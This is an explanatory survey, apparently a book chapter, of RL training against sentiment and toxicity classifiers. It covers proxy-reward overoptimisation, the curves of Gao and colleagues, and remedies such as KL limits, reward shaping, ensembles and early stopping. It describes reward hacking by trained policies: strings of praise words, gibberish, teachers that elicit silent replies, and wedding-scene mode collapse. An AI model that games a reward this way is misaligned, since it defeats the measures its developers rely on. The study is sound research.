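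This second comparison separates two possible causes of failure. A policy trained on a learned reward may do badly because the reward model is wrong or because the optimiser is weak. PPO with the true reward has no reward model, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation. Longer training might reduce that shortfall. The earlier PPO policies were also well short of their optimum after two million continuations, and training them for longer closed most of the gap. The DPO result is good evidence that DPO optimises this score better than PPO with modest effort, but weaker evidence about what PPO could achieve with more tuning.

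### What the curves leave out

Amini and colleagues similarly compared DPO with their offset version of it, training on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. The offset version produced all the points on the Pareto front at the smallest and largest sizes, and 66% of them at the middle size. In a separate test, it reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the score difference, and at a divergence of about 1 when the offset was the raw difference.

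A single average can mislead. With 10,000 pairs, the probability of positive sentiment was slightly closer to its maximum of 1 than with 7,500, but the KL divergence was about ten times as large.

The reward in this experiment also jumped oddly where the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. If the classifier labeled a text negative, the reward was 1 minus the probability of negative; if it labeled the text positive, the reward was 1 plus the probability of positive. A text with a 49% probability of being positive therefore got 0.49, and one with 51% got 1.51, though the classifier barely distinguished them. The comparison was still fair because both methods were scored the same way, but such a comparison depends little on whether the scores make sense.

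In these experiments the classifier both labels the training pairs and grades the results. If it mistakes a sarcastic review for an enthusiastic one, a policy that writes more sarcastic reviews gets a better grade, and so does the method that trained it. The DPO paper's human study covered summaries of forum posts but not the film reviews. The KL divergence doesn't replace human judgment, because it measures how much the policy has changed, not whether readers would welcome the change.

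In the book experiment, the policy trained directly on the classifier's logit did well by that measure, and there was no reason to expect a policy trained on human choices to score higher. Yet people preferred the output of the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time. A known reward can show which algorithm optimises a given score better, but other evidence is needed to show whether the score was worth optimising.

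### A word list as the reward

A reward can be even simpler than a classifier. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, rewarded film reviews with VADER, a list of words that human raters had scored from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Each word's value is the average of ten ratings. The reward for a text s, which includes the prefix, is

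Reward(s) = clip[(1/5) · Σ V(token), −10, +10],

where V(token) is the word's value. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "loved" 2.9 and "bad" −2.5. A text that contains each of them once, and no other word on the list, gets (3.1 + 2.9 − 2.5)/5 = 0.7. The team clipped the total because PPO training collapsed when the rewards had no limit.

Anyone can see exactly what this reward favours and how to exploit it. "Great" adds 0.62 even in "not great", a longer text can score higher than a shorter one, and writing "great" seventeen times reaches the maximum. Finding such exploits in a neural classifier requires a search.

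Marks and colleagues wanted to find out what models learn from a reward, and they chose the word list because its scores are open to inspection. They trained three small models with PPO, then fitted probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate the value each model had learned for each word. The rank correlation between these estimates and the list was clearly above chance for only one model, and it was just 0.09. For another model, the probe estimated −0.81 for "precious", which the list scores at 2.7.

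The probes did better at predicting a word's sign, which they got right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones across the three models. They were also more accurate for words that the trained model wrote often. That makes sense, since a policy is rewarded only for what it writes and has little chance to learn the value of a word it seldom uses. But the probes may have missed information that the models contained, so the weak correlations don't prove that the models learned the list badly.

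### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Experiments still use film-review sentiment, often with models that are very small by current standards. One likely reason is that these experiments need little computation. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to choose the pairs that labellers should compare, which requires many complete training runs. It repeats the DPO set-up, with GPT-2-large and the same RoBERTa classifier. Each run took between several minutes and about an hour on a modern graphics processor, so the experimenters could train once for each value of β and plot a full curve of reward against divergence.

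Other researchers use the classifier to simulate human preferences. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) does this because the film reviews come without human preference labels. It feeds the classifier's scores into the Bradley–Terry model to get the probability that one completion is preferred to another. Researchers can then check an estimate of these preferences against the true values, which a survey of real people would not provide.

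*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates a majority that cares only about brevity and a minority whose reward is 70% a sentiment classifier's score and 30% brevity. Experimenters can set the minority's share of the data, for instance at 1% or 20%, and measure how well the trained model serves the minority. The classifier's accuracy hardly matters here, because the experiment only needs the minority to have a consistent preference that differs from the majority's.

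Researchers also still use the task to compare methods. *PITA* (2025) tests a way of steering a model while it writes, using 5,000 prompts and a classifier's logit as the reward. It claims the best result among methods that learn only from preferences, a separate category from methods that see the true reward. The two categories can be separated only because the true reward is known.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) adds small controllers that alter the internal activations of a model already trained with DPO. At one setting, a version of the controller trained on that model reached a reward of 0.916 at a divergence of 0.024 nats per token, and a fuller version reached 0.963 at 0.043. Because the fuller version has both higher reward and higher divergence, the paper rightly doesn't rank the two without a comparison at equal divergence.

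Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they all describe the task as IMDb sentiment. The classifiers differ, and some papers report a logit while others report a score with an upper limit. Papers may also measure divergence per token or over the whole text. A divergence of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 100 tokens, so it is comparable to the DPO paper's PPO targets of 3 to 12 nats even though the number is much smaller. Comparisons within a paper are informative because they use the same score and the same measure of divergence for every method.

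*dFlowGRPO* (2026) trains a discrete flow model, a text generator that doesn't have to write from left to right, to complete reviews with a requested sentiment. The reward is the classifier's probability of that sentiment plus the share of distinct words in the 32 generated tokens. The second term penalises repetition such as "easily easily easily". Training raised the success rate from 60% to 99% and the average reward from 1.52 to 1.99, out of a maximum of 2.

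A score this close to the maximum leaves little room to compare methods and reveals little about the writing. A list of 32 different words of praise in random order would get the maximum distinctness score and might well score highly with the classifier too. The added term blocks one known kind of gibberish, and only the KL penalty, with a coefficient of just 0.01, discourages the other kinds.

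## What happens when a classifier's score is pushed too far

Training can make a classifier's rare mistakes common if the misjudged texts get the highest scores. How common the mistakes become depends on how strongly training optimizes for the score.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose that a reference model writes neutral sentences 89.9% of the time and cheerful ones 10% of the time. Once in a thousand samples it writes a meaningless string of praise words. A classifier sensibly gives the neutral sentences a logit of 0 and the cheerful ones a logit of 3, but it gives the nonsense 9.2, a probability of 0.9999. It is therefore right about 99.9% of what the reference model writes. With the logit as the reward, the optimal policy changes as follows when β falls and the score counts for more:

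| β | Average logit | Cheerful text | Nonsense | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 19% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 31% | 7% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 7.60 | 16% | 77% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.21 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 6.9 |

The average score rises with each row, but the share of cheerful text triples and then collapses, so overoptimisation begins between β = 2 and β = 1.

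In this example, the reference model already wrote the nonsense occasionally. Real training can also reach text that the reference model would almost never write, because each batch of samples comes from the current policy. An update makes some odd phrasing more common, and the next batch contains odder versions of it. Before long the classifier is scoring text unlike the reviews used to measure its accuracy, so the 99.9% figure no longer applies.

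Testing on fresh prompts doesn't reveal the problem. Lambert points out that the policy also earns higher scores on validation data, and calls this a failure of measurement rather than generalisation. The run appears successful until someone checks the outputs with something other than the score.

### The curve of true quality against optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline by using a large reward model in place of human raters, much as the sentiment experiments had used a classifier. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded how the gold score changed.

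The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first term represents the benefit of optimisation and the second the damage. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

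Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

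Why does the true score fall instead of levelling off? Ordinary noise can't explain it. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the real gain keeps growing as the apparent gain does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that leave the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. This is their interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

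The set-up was also more favourable than the usual use of a ready-made classifier, because each proxy was trained on the gold model's own labels for the task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### What later work has changed

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The curve fits well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fits about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

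Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the proxy learns from M comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy with a divergence budget of K nats can then gain at most

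σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7. Divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the limit, and ten times as much data would increase that threshold by only 2.3 nats.

To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the best gold score each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. But log M itself explained 99.0%, and it fitted this proxy slightly better than the square root did when the labels were noisy. Returns certainly diminish steeply, but it is less clear that they follow the square root of log M. The test used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled outputs, with no policy training or human labels.

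The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse, because its proxy is the best possible estimate from the available comparisons, and maximising such an estimate does no harm on average. A real classifier has no such guarantee on strange text. By analogy, though, the theory still suggests that a longer training run doesn't justify a larger divergence, since the data behind a ready-made classifier is fixed.

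### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested whether a limit on divergence keeps a policy from over-optimizing a sentiment reward. Their policy wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each completed student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as a reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The reward seems reasonable because an encouraging teacher should get happier replies.

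The team first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't tune it, because either the reward outweighed the penalty or the policy learned nothing. They then built a policy network whose total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation cannot exceed a fixed budget, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The policies learned to produce empty exchanges. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and an empty exchange takes few tokens. If it takes 8, the transcript fits 32 of them, for a total of 16 points. Friendly exchanges of 40 tokens would total at most 6. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. The 10-nat policy's budget was too small to make that change or to keep the student silent reliably, but the policy used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

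GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the untrained base model a better teacher than the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7%, with margins of error of about 4 points. The 10-nat policy beat the more heavily optimised 20-nat policy in 82.3%.

The classifier made no obvious mistake here, because 0.5 is a sensible score for an empty string. The problem came from adding up the scores, which let many empty replies outweigh a few happy ones, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

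### Why ten nats can buy so much

A policy can behave very differently from the reference model even when its divergence per token is small. If a policy always does something that the reference model does with probability q, and otherwise writes as the reference model would, its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/q). A limit of 10 nats, or 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens, therefore lets a policy do in every conversation what the reference model does in one out of 22,000. At 20 nats, the figure is one in 485 million.

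Repetitive behaviour adds especially little to the divergence from the reference model. Suppose that Mixtral, the reference model, gives the first silent turn a probability of 2%. Forcing that turn adds log 50, or 3.9 nats. After one silence, another is more plausible, perhaps 20%, and adds 1.6 nats. The next two, at 60% and 90%, add 0.5 and 0.1. Thirty further turns at 99% add 0.3 nats in all. These probabilities are invented, but in the measurements too, a large part of the divergence came from the first few replies. When the team lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, silence was about as frequent for the 10-nat policy and more frequent for the 20-nat one. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

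A change at a few tokens can also determine the rest of the output. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then gave it longer numbers than it had seen. A wrong choice at certain "critical tokens", where the model had to split up the longer number, always led to a wrong answer. To make these choices easier to change, the team weakened the KL penalty where the original model was unsure, which improved learning. The task was only arithmetic, but it shows that the size of a change in probability can be a poor guide to its effect.

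Cohen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about an ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter ones more weight. For each program that imitates a person, there is a slightly longer one that imitates the person until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so the predictor must give the second program some weight. The penalty for a policy that switches to the second program's behaviour depends on the length of the added instructions, however much human behaviour is in the predictor's data.

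So a policy can stay close to a model that imitates human writers without staying close to the writers themselves. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from human conversation, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates human conversation.

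The evidence comes from only one task, with an old model as the judge. The team also discarded one of its four 10-nat runs because that policy had earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe runs in which optimisation succeeded. The theory assumes an ideal predictor, which no real network is. The experiment also tests only part of the argument, that training can, with little KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

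### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a GPT model that a team at OpenAI accidentally trained too hard against a positive-sentiment reward. The model's continuations then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The post gives this account secondhand, from Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, and introduces it with the words "It was something like this".

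The post gives no samples, counts or training details for this episode, and the only prompts came from a fiction dataset. Its main subject is a different model, text-davinci-002. In a correction at the top, the author admits having wrongly believed for months that OpenAI trained that model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, but it is a reason not to rely on details that nobody recorded at the time. A later reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, disputes that such training generally makes models repetitive, but accepts that overoptimised policies produce less varied output.

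The story is still plausible. If a classifier is slightly more confident about weddings than about other happy events, the highest-scoring ending for almost any beginning is a wedding, and a weakly constrained policy will learn to write one. The story illustrates the mechanism well, but it is very weak evidence of how often this happens or at what divergence.

### Limiting the divergence and the reward

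A stronger KL penalty helps mostly by stopping the policy earlier. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same divergence from the starting policy, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one but the same gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower proxy reward with a better win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. They also compared several ways of reshaping the reward for a model with 2 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, these were the win rates against the starting model, adjusted for the length of the answers:

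| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Score from a weight-averaged reward model | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to lie between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

Clipping failed where a fixed ceiling succeeded, probably because the clipping limits followed the running mean, so the upper limit rose with the policy's scores. The log-sigmoid, which Wang and colleagues recommended, has no lower limit, and it didn't prevent the decline in this test.

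The winning method subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies σ, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For a classifier, σ of the logit is the probability p, so rewarding p instead of the logit can give much the same protection. However, part of the benefit may come from stabler training rather than from limiting the effect of misjudged text. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards destabilise it. The advantage shrank with a training method that has no critic. The experiments also used preference reward models rather than classifiers, and another language model judged the results.

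### Using several scorers

Averaging several classifiers should help if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much. If J scorers have errors with the same variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

s² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

If each scorer's error has variance s², averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the variance to 0.2s². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.68s², about what one and a half independent scorers would give, and adding more scorers with the same correlation can't bring it below 0.6s². Five sentiment classifiers trained on similar reviews might well have errors this correlated.

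A more cautious design lowers the reward wherever the scorers disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this pessimism as a natural response to policies that produce outputs the scorer can't judge reliably. But disagreement shows only the errors that the scorers don't share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared errors. If every classifier overrates a wedding scene by two points, the scores are identical to those for a scene that really is two points better, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

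Fu and colleagues tested a weight-averaged reward model, which is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute because it merges several trained models into one. It raised the win rate from near zero to 60.7%, though simple rescaling did better.

### Retraining the scorer and stopping in time

Shared errors call for retraining the scorer on the policy's current outputs, as Liu recommends for goal classifiers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists such retraining among the main families of remedies. Gao and colleagues estimate its value from their curve. If the team retrains the scorer k times at equal distances along the way, the gold score at a total distance d rises by

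b · d · log k.

Four rounds would add 1.39 · b · d. The estimate assumes that each fresh scorer is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It implies that the best attainable gold score is proportional to the number of rounds. That can't continue for ever, and Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail beyond some point, though they ran no experiment on it. Retraining also removes the main appeal of a ready-made classifier, because somebody has to label the policy's outputs.

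Early stopping needs fewer labels. The developer saves the policy at intervals, measures each version with a second scorer not used in training, and keeps the best one. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, the raw score kept rising while the policy's win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell, so this check would have caught the decline. Bounding the reward made it easier to choose when to stop, because the win rate stayed high for longer and a plateau in the reward was a usable signal.

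The second scorer's task is easier than the first's, because it only chooses among, say, ten saved versions and no policy trains against it, but it still has to make different mistakes from the first. Another classifier trained on the same reviews may give high scores to the same nonsense, and Afrin and Shihab note that even a judge kept out of training is not necessarily independent. They recommend two outside measures of different kinds, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge model. Sentiment has no exact check, so a person who reads a few dozen outputs from each saved version is probably the more useful second scorer.

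## Toxicity control: training against a toxicity score

Toxicity training uses the same loop as sentiment training, but with the score reversed. The model continues a prompt, a classifier estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic, and the reward is

r(x, y) = 1 − t(y),

where t(y) is the classifier's score between 0 and 1. "You're late, but come in" might score 0.03 and earn 0.97, while an insult that scores 0.92 earns 0.08. Most of the experiments below took their scores from Perspective API, a Google service that counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Its scores are meant to be read as probabilities, though how far they deserve that reading is disputed.

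Like the sentiment reward p, this reward stays between 0 and 1, so no text can get an extreme score, but training changes the model only slightly unless β is small.

### Rare failures and a weak signal

Toxicity training aims to remove a few bad outputs, because the typical output is already acceptable, whereas sentiment training changes the typical output. If 97 of 100 continuations have a toxicity of 0.05 and three have 0.80, and the reward is 1 minus toxicity, the average reward is 0.9275. With that average as the baseline, each harmless continuation is about 0.02 above it and each toxic one about 0.73 below, so the three toxic samples together carry as much weight as the other 97.

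The model therefore learns very little from a batch without a toxic sample, and such batches become more common as training succeeds. Once only one continuation in 700 is toxic, about one in eleven batches of 64 contains a toxic one.

*GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be a serious problem for an application. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would send 10,000 toxic ones.

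### The worst of 25 continuations

The standard test comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, became the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Two measures summarise the result:

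- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, also reports the plain average over all continuations. An invented example with two prompts shows how much that average can hide:

| | Model A | Model B |
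|---|---|---|
| Scores on prompt 1 | 24 at 0.02, one at 0.90 | 25 at 0.10 |
| Scores on prompt 2 | 25 at 0.02 | 25 at 0.10 |
| Average toxicity | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity probability | 50% | 0% |

Model A has the lower average toxicity score, so it would earn the higher average reward, 0.96 against 0.90, even though only model A ever produces insults. Training on 1 − t therefore optimises the average score, not the high-toxicity tail that the benchmark measures.

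Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. GPT-2 scored 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. GPT-3, which is far larger, did no better on the non-toxic prompts, at 50%. The risk for a single continuation is much lower. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that about 2.6% of continuations were toxic.

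Both measures rise with the number of continuations, so a figure based on 25 can't be compared with one based on four. Results can differ even between similar set-ups. In a later paper discussed below, Faal and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 23% for the same size of GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, with 20 continuations each. Going from 25 continuations to 20 can lower the earlier figure by at most a fifth, to about 38%, so something else must differ, such as the selection of prompts or the version of Perspective.

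Before anyone tried reinforcement learning on this benchmark, Gehman and colleagues tested simpler remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to only 43%. Further training on non-toxic web pages lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation, lowered it to 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. For 327 prompts, every model tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9.

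### Quark: sorting samples by reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective's score as a reward but avoided most of the machinery of PPO. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations, and Perspective scores them.
2. A program sorts all the samples collected so far by reward and divides them into five equal groups. Each group has its own marker token.
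3. The model trains on the samples by ordinary next-word prediction, with the group's marker in front of each one.

The model always generates text from the best group's marker, both during and after training. The toxic samples are still useful, because the model learns to associate them with a marker that it never generates from. Like best-of-n sampling, the method uses only the order of the scores.

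Quark also has a KL penalty, but with the two models swapped. It averages over the reference model's next-token distribution instead of the policy's, so it mainly penalizes the policy for giving low probability to tokens that the reference model would be likely to choose.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 85,000 of the prompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic ones, with 25 continuations per prompt. The table compares Quark with PPO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. One of these, DExperts, steers each token with a pair of small models, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text.

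| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, untrained | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A value of 11 means that GPT-2 XL is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. Low values usually indicate fluent text, but repetitive text can score well too, so the experimenters also count distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text. The older methods nearly tripled the perplexity. The two reinforcement learning methods kept it much closer to the original model's and cut toxicity far more, but slightly reduced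 diversity. On story prompts from a different dataset, Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 61% to 1.8%.

The human evaluation is less decisive. When raters compared pairs of texts from the main test, they found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with both PPO and the model trained further on non-toxic text, with each side judged less toxic in 12% of cases. Yet Perspective had given that last model a toxicity probability of 36%, ten times Quark's. These findings are compatible, because a probability of 36% corresponds to roughly one toxic continuation in fifty, which comparisons of single texts will seldom catch. The ranking of the models on these rare toxic continuations therefore depends on Perspective, which also supplied the reward.

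### A classifier that also learns about identity

Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless text that mentions a minority group. A policy trained against such a classifier can lower its toxicity score by not mentioning minority groups. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to fix the classifier's bias by training it on six tasks at once, using 1.8 million online comments with human ratings. One task was to detect toxicity, and another was to name its kind, such as threat or insult. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, ethnic group or sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. Learning to recognise "Muslim" as a religious term was meant to make the network less likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

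They then trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO, using the classifier's toxicity output as the reward, positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text. They called the method Reinforce-Detoxify. A controller like the one described earlier steered the KL divergence towards 18 nats, three times the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for their vivid description task.

The toxicity probability over 20 continuations, as measured by Perspective, fell from 70% to 4% on toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% on non-toxic ones. Because Perspective was not the training reward here, this is better evidence than a test with the classifier used for training, although both classifiers learned from ratings of online comments.

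Faal and colleagues also tested prompts from Wikipedia that mention particular groups. For prompts about African Americans, the toxicity probability fell from 45% to 2% and perplexity fell slightly. For prompts about religion, toxicity fell by a similar amount, but perplexity rose from 71 to 95, the only large increase among the seven groups. The policy had evidently moved away from normal writing about religion.

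The extra tasks made the classifier better overall. It found 90% of toxic comments, up from 71%, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, up from 83%. But the experiment doesn't establish that the extra tasks removed the bias, because these figures cover toxicity detection in general, not harmless comments about minorities. Low toxicity on prompts about a group also doesn't show that the model still writes about the group, since it could have changed the subject.

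Removing the KL penalty again produced gibberish, this time with an official tone. One continuation began "The Government has said that the" and then repeated "Recomm". Another mentioned a government statement and ended in "cour cour cour". Training for positive sentiment had produced strings of praise, but the policy can get a toxicity reward just by avoiding toxic text, so it drifted towards dull text instead.

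### Rewarding the change after each sentence

One score for a whole text doesn't show which part was toxic. If a five-sentence story contains one insult, the update makes all five sentences less likely. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, therefore query Perspective after every sentence. The reward for sentence j is the fall in toxicity that it causes:

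rⱼ = t(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − t(y₁ … yⱼ).

Suppose that the model writes three sentences about a neighbour, and that an empty text scores 0. The scores here are invented:

| Sentence | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "He said the fence was on his land." | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| "He is a stupid, greedy pig." | 0.62 | −0.58 |
| "We agreed to measure it on Saturday." | 0.50 | +0.12 |

The second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty. The third receives a small positive reward because it makes the whole text read as slightly less hostile.

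The three rewards add up to −0.50, the negative of the final score. The total always equals the negative of the final score because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. It is therefore 1 less than the usual reward, here 1 − 0.50, for every text, so the optimal policy is unchanged if training doesn't discount later rewards. The policy also can't inflate its total by writing more sentences, or by adding an insult and then softening it. The teacher in the earlier experiment lacked this safeguard because it collected a separate score for every reply.

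Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with both versions of the reward and let it write up to 48 tokens. The highest toxicity among four continuations, averaged over prompts, was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Perplexity was 9.6, 11.8 and 9.8 respectively, and diversity hardly changed. Since both rewards have the same optimum, the improvement must come from more efficient learning, and toxicity did fall much faster during training with the sentence reward. The version with one reward per text might have caught up with longer training. The sentence reward requires more calls to the classifier.

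*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) adds feedback on individual words from a second language model. The policy still receives 1 − t at the end, but GPT-3.5 also marks the passages responsible for the score, and the tokens in them get an extra reward. On the test set that Lu and colleagues used, this cut the toxicity probability to 0.7%, with a perplexity of 11.7, compared with toxicity probabilities of 4.4% for PPO and 3.5% for Quark. Giving the extra rewards to random tokens didn't help, so the gain depended on marking the right words. Unlike the sentence reward, these extra rewards don't cancel, so training partly optimises for GPT-3.5's toxicity labels.

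### From continuations to chat

All these experiments used GPT-2 or models that simply continue a text, apart from a test by Cao and colleagues with Llama 2. A chat assistant has a harder task because it has to answer people, including abusive ones. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, against a hate-speech classifier and then tested them with Perspective on 5,549 toxic prompts. The share of toxic completions fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for the smaller model and from 0.10 to 0.08 for the larger. Ordinary fine-tuning on written replies to hate speech did slightly better for the smaller model (0.09) and equally well for the larger (0.08).

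These gains are much smaller than the earlier ones. The training and test classifiers differed, which makes large gains harder, but the models and prompts also differed from those in the earlier work, so the cause is unclear. A reply can also get a low toxicity score and still be a poor answer. In one published example, the prompt was a racist remark about people's looks. The fine-tuned model objected that the statement was offensive. The model trained by reinforcement learning praised the remark as "remarkable" prose by a fan of one "Stan Dickens", then said that we are all brothers and sisters. Perspective scored that reply 0.32, well below the threshold for toxicity.

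### Safety classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train against classifiers of harmful text, but toxicity is now a small part of what they detect. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, and trained a pointwise safety model on them. This model scored the whole output, including the reasoning before the answer, because harmful content can appear there too. A separate model, trained on 66,000 comparisons, scored helpfulness, and other rewards covered correct answers, format and the use of a single language.

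Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and got only that set's reward. On safety prompts, no helpfulness score offset the safety score, so keeping the model useful depended on the other prompts. DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

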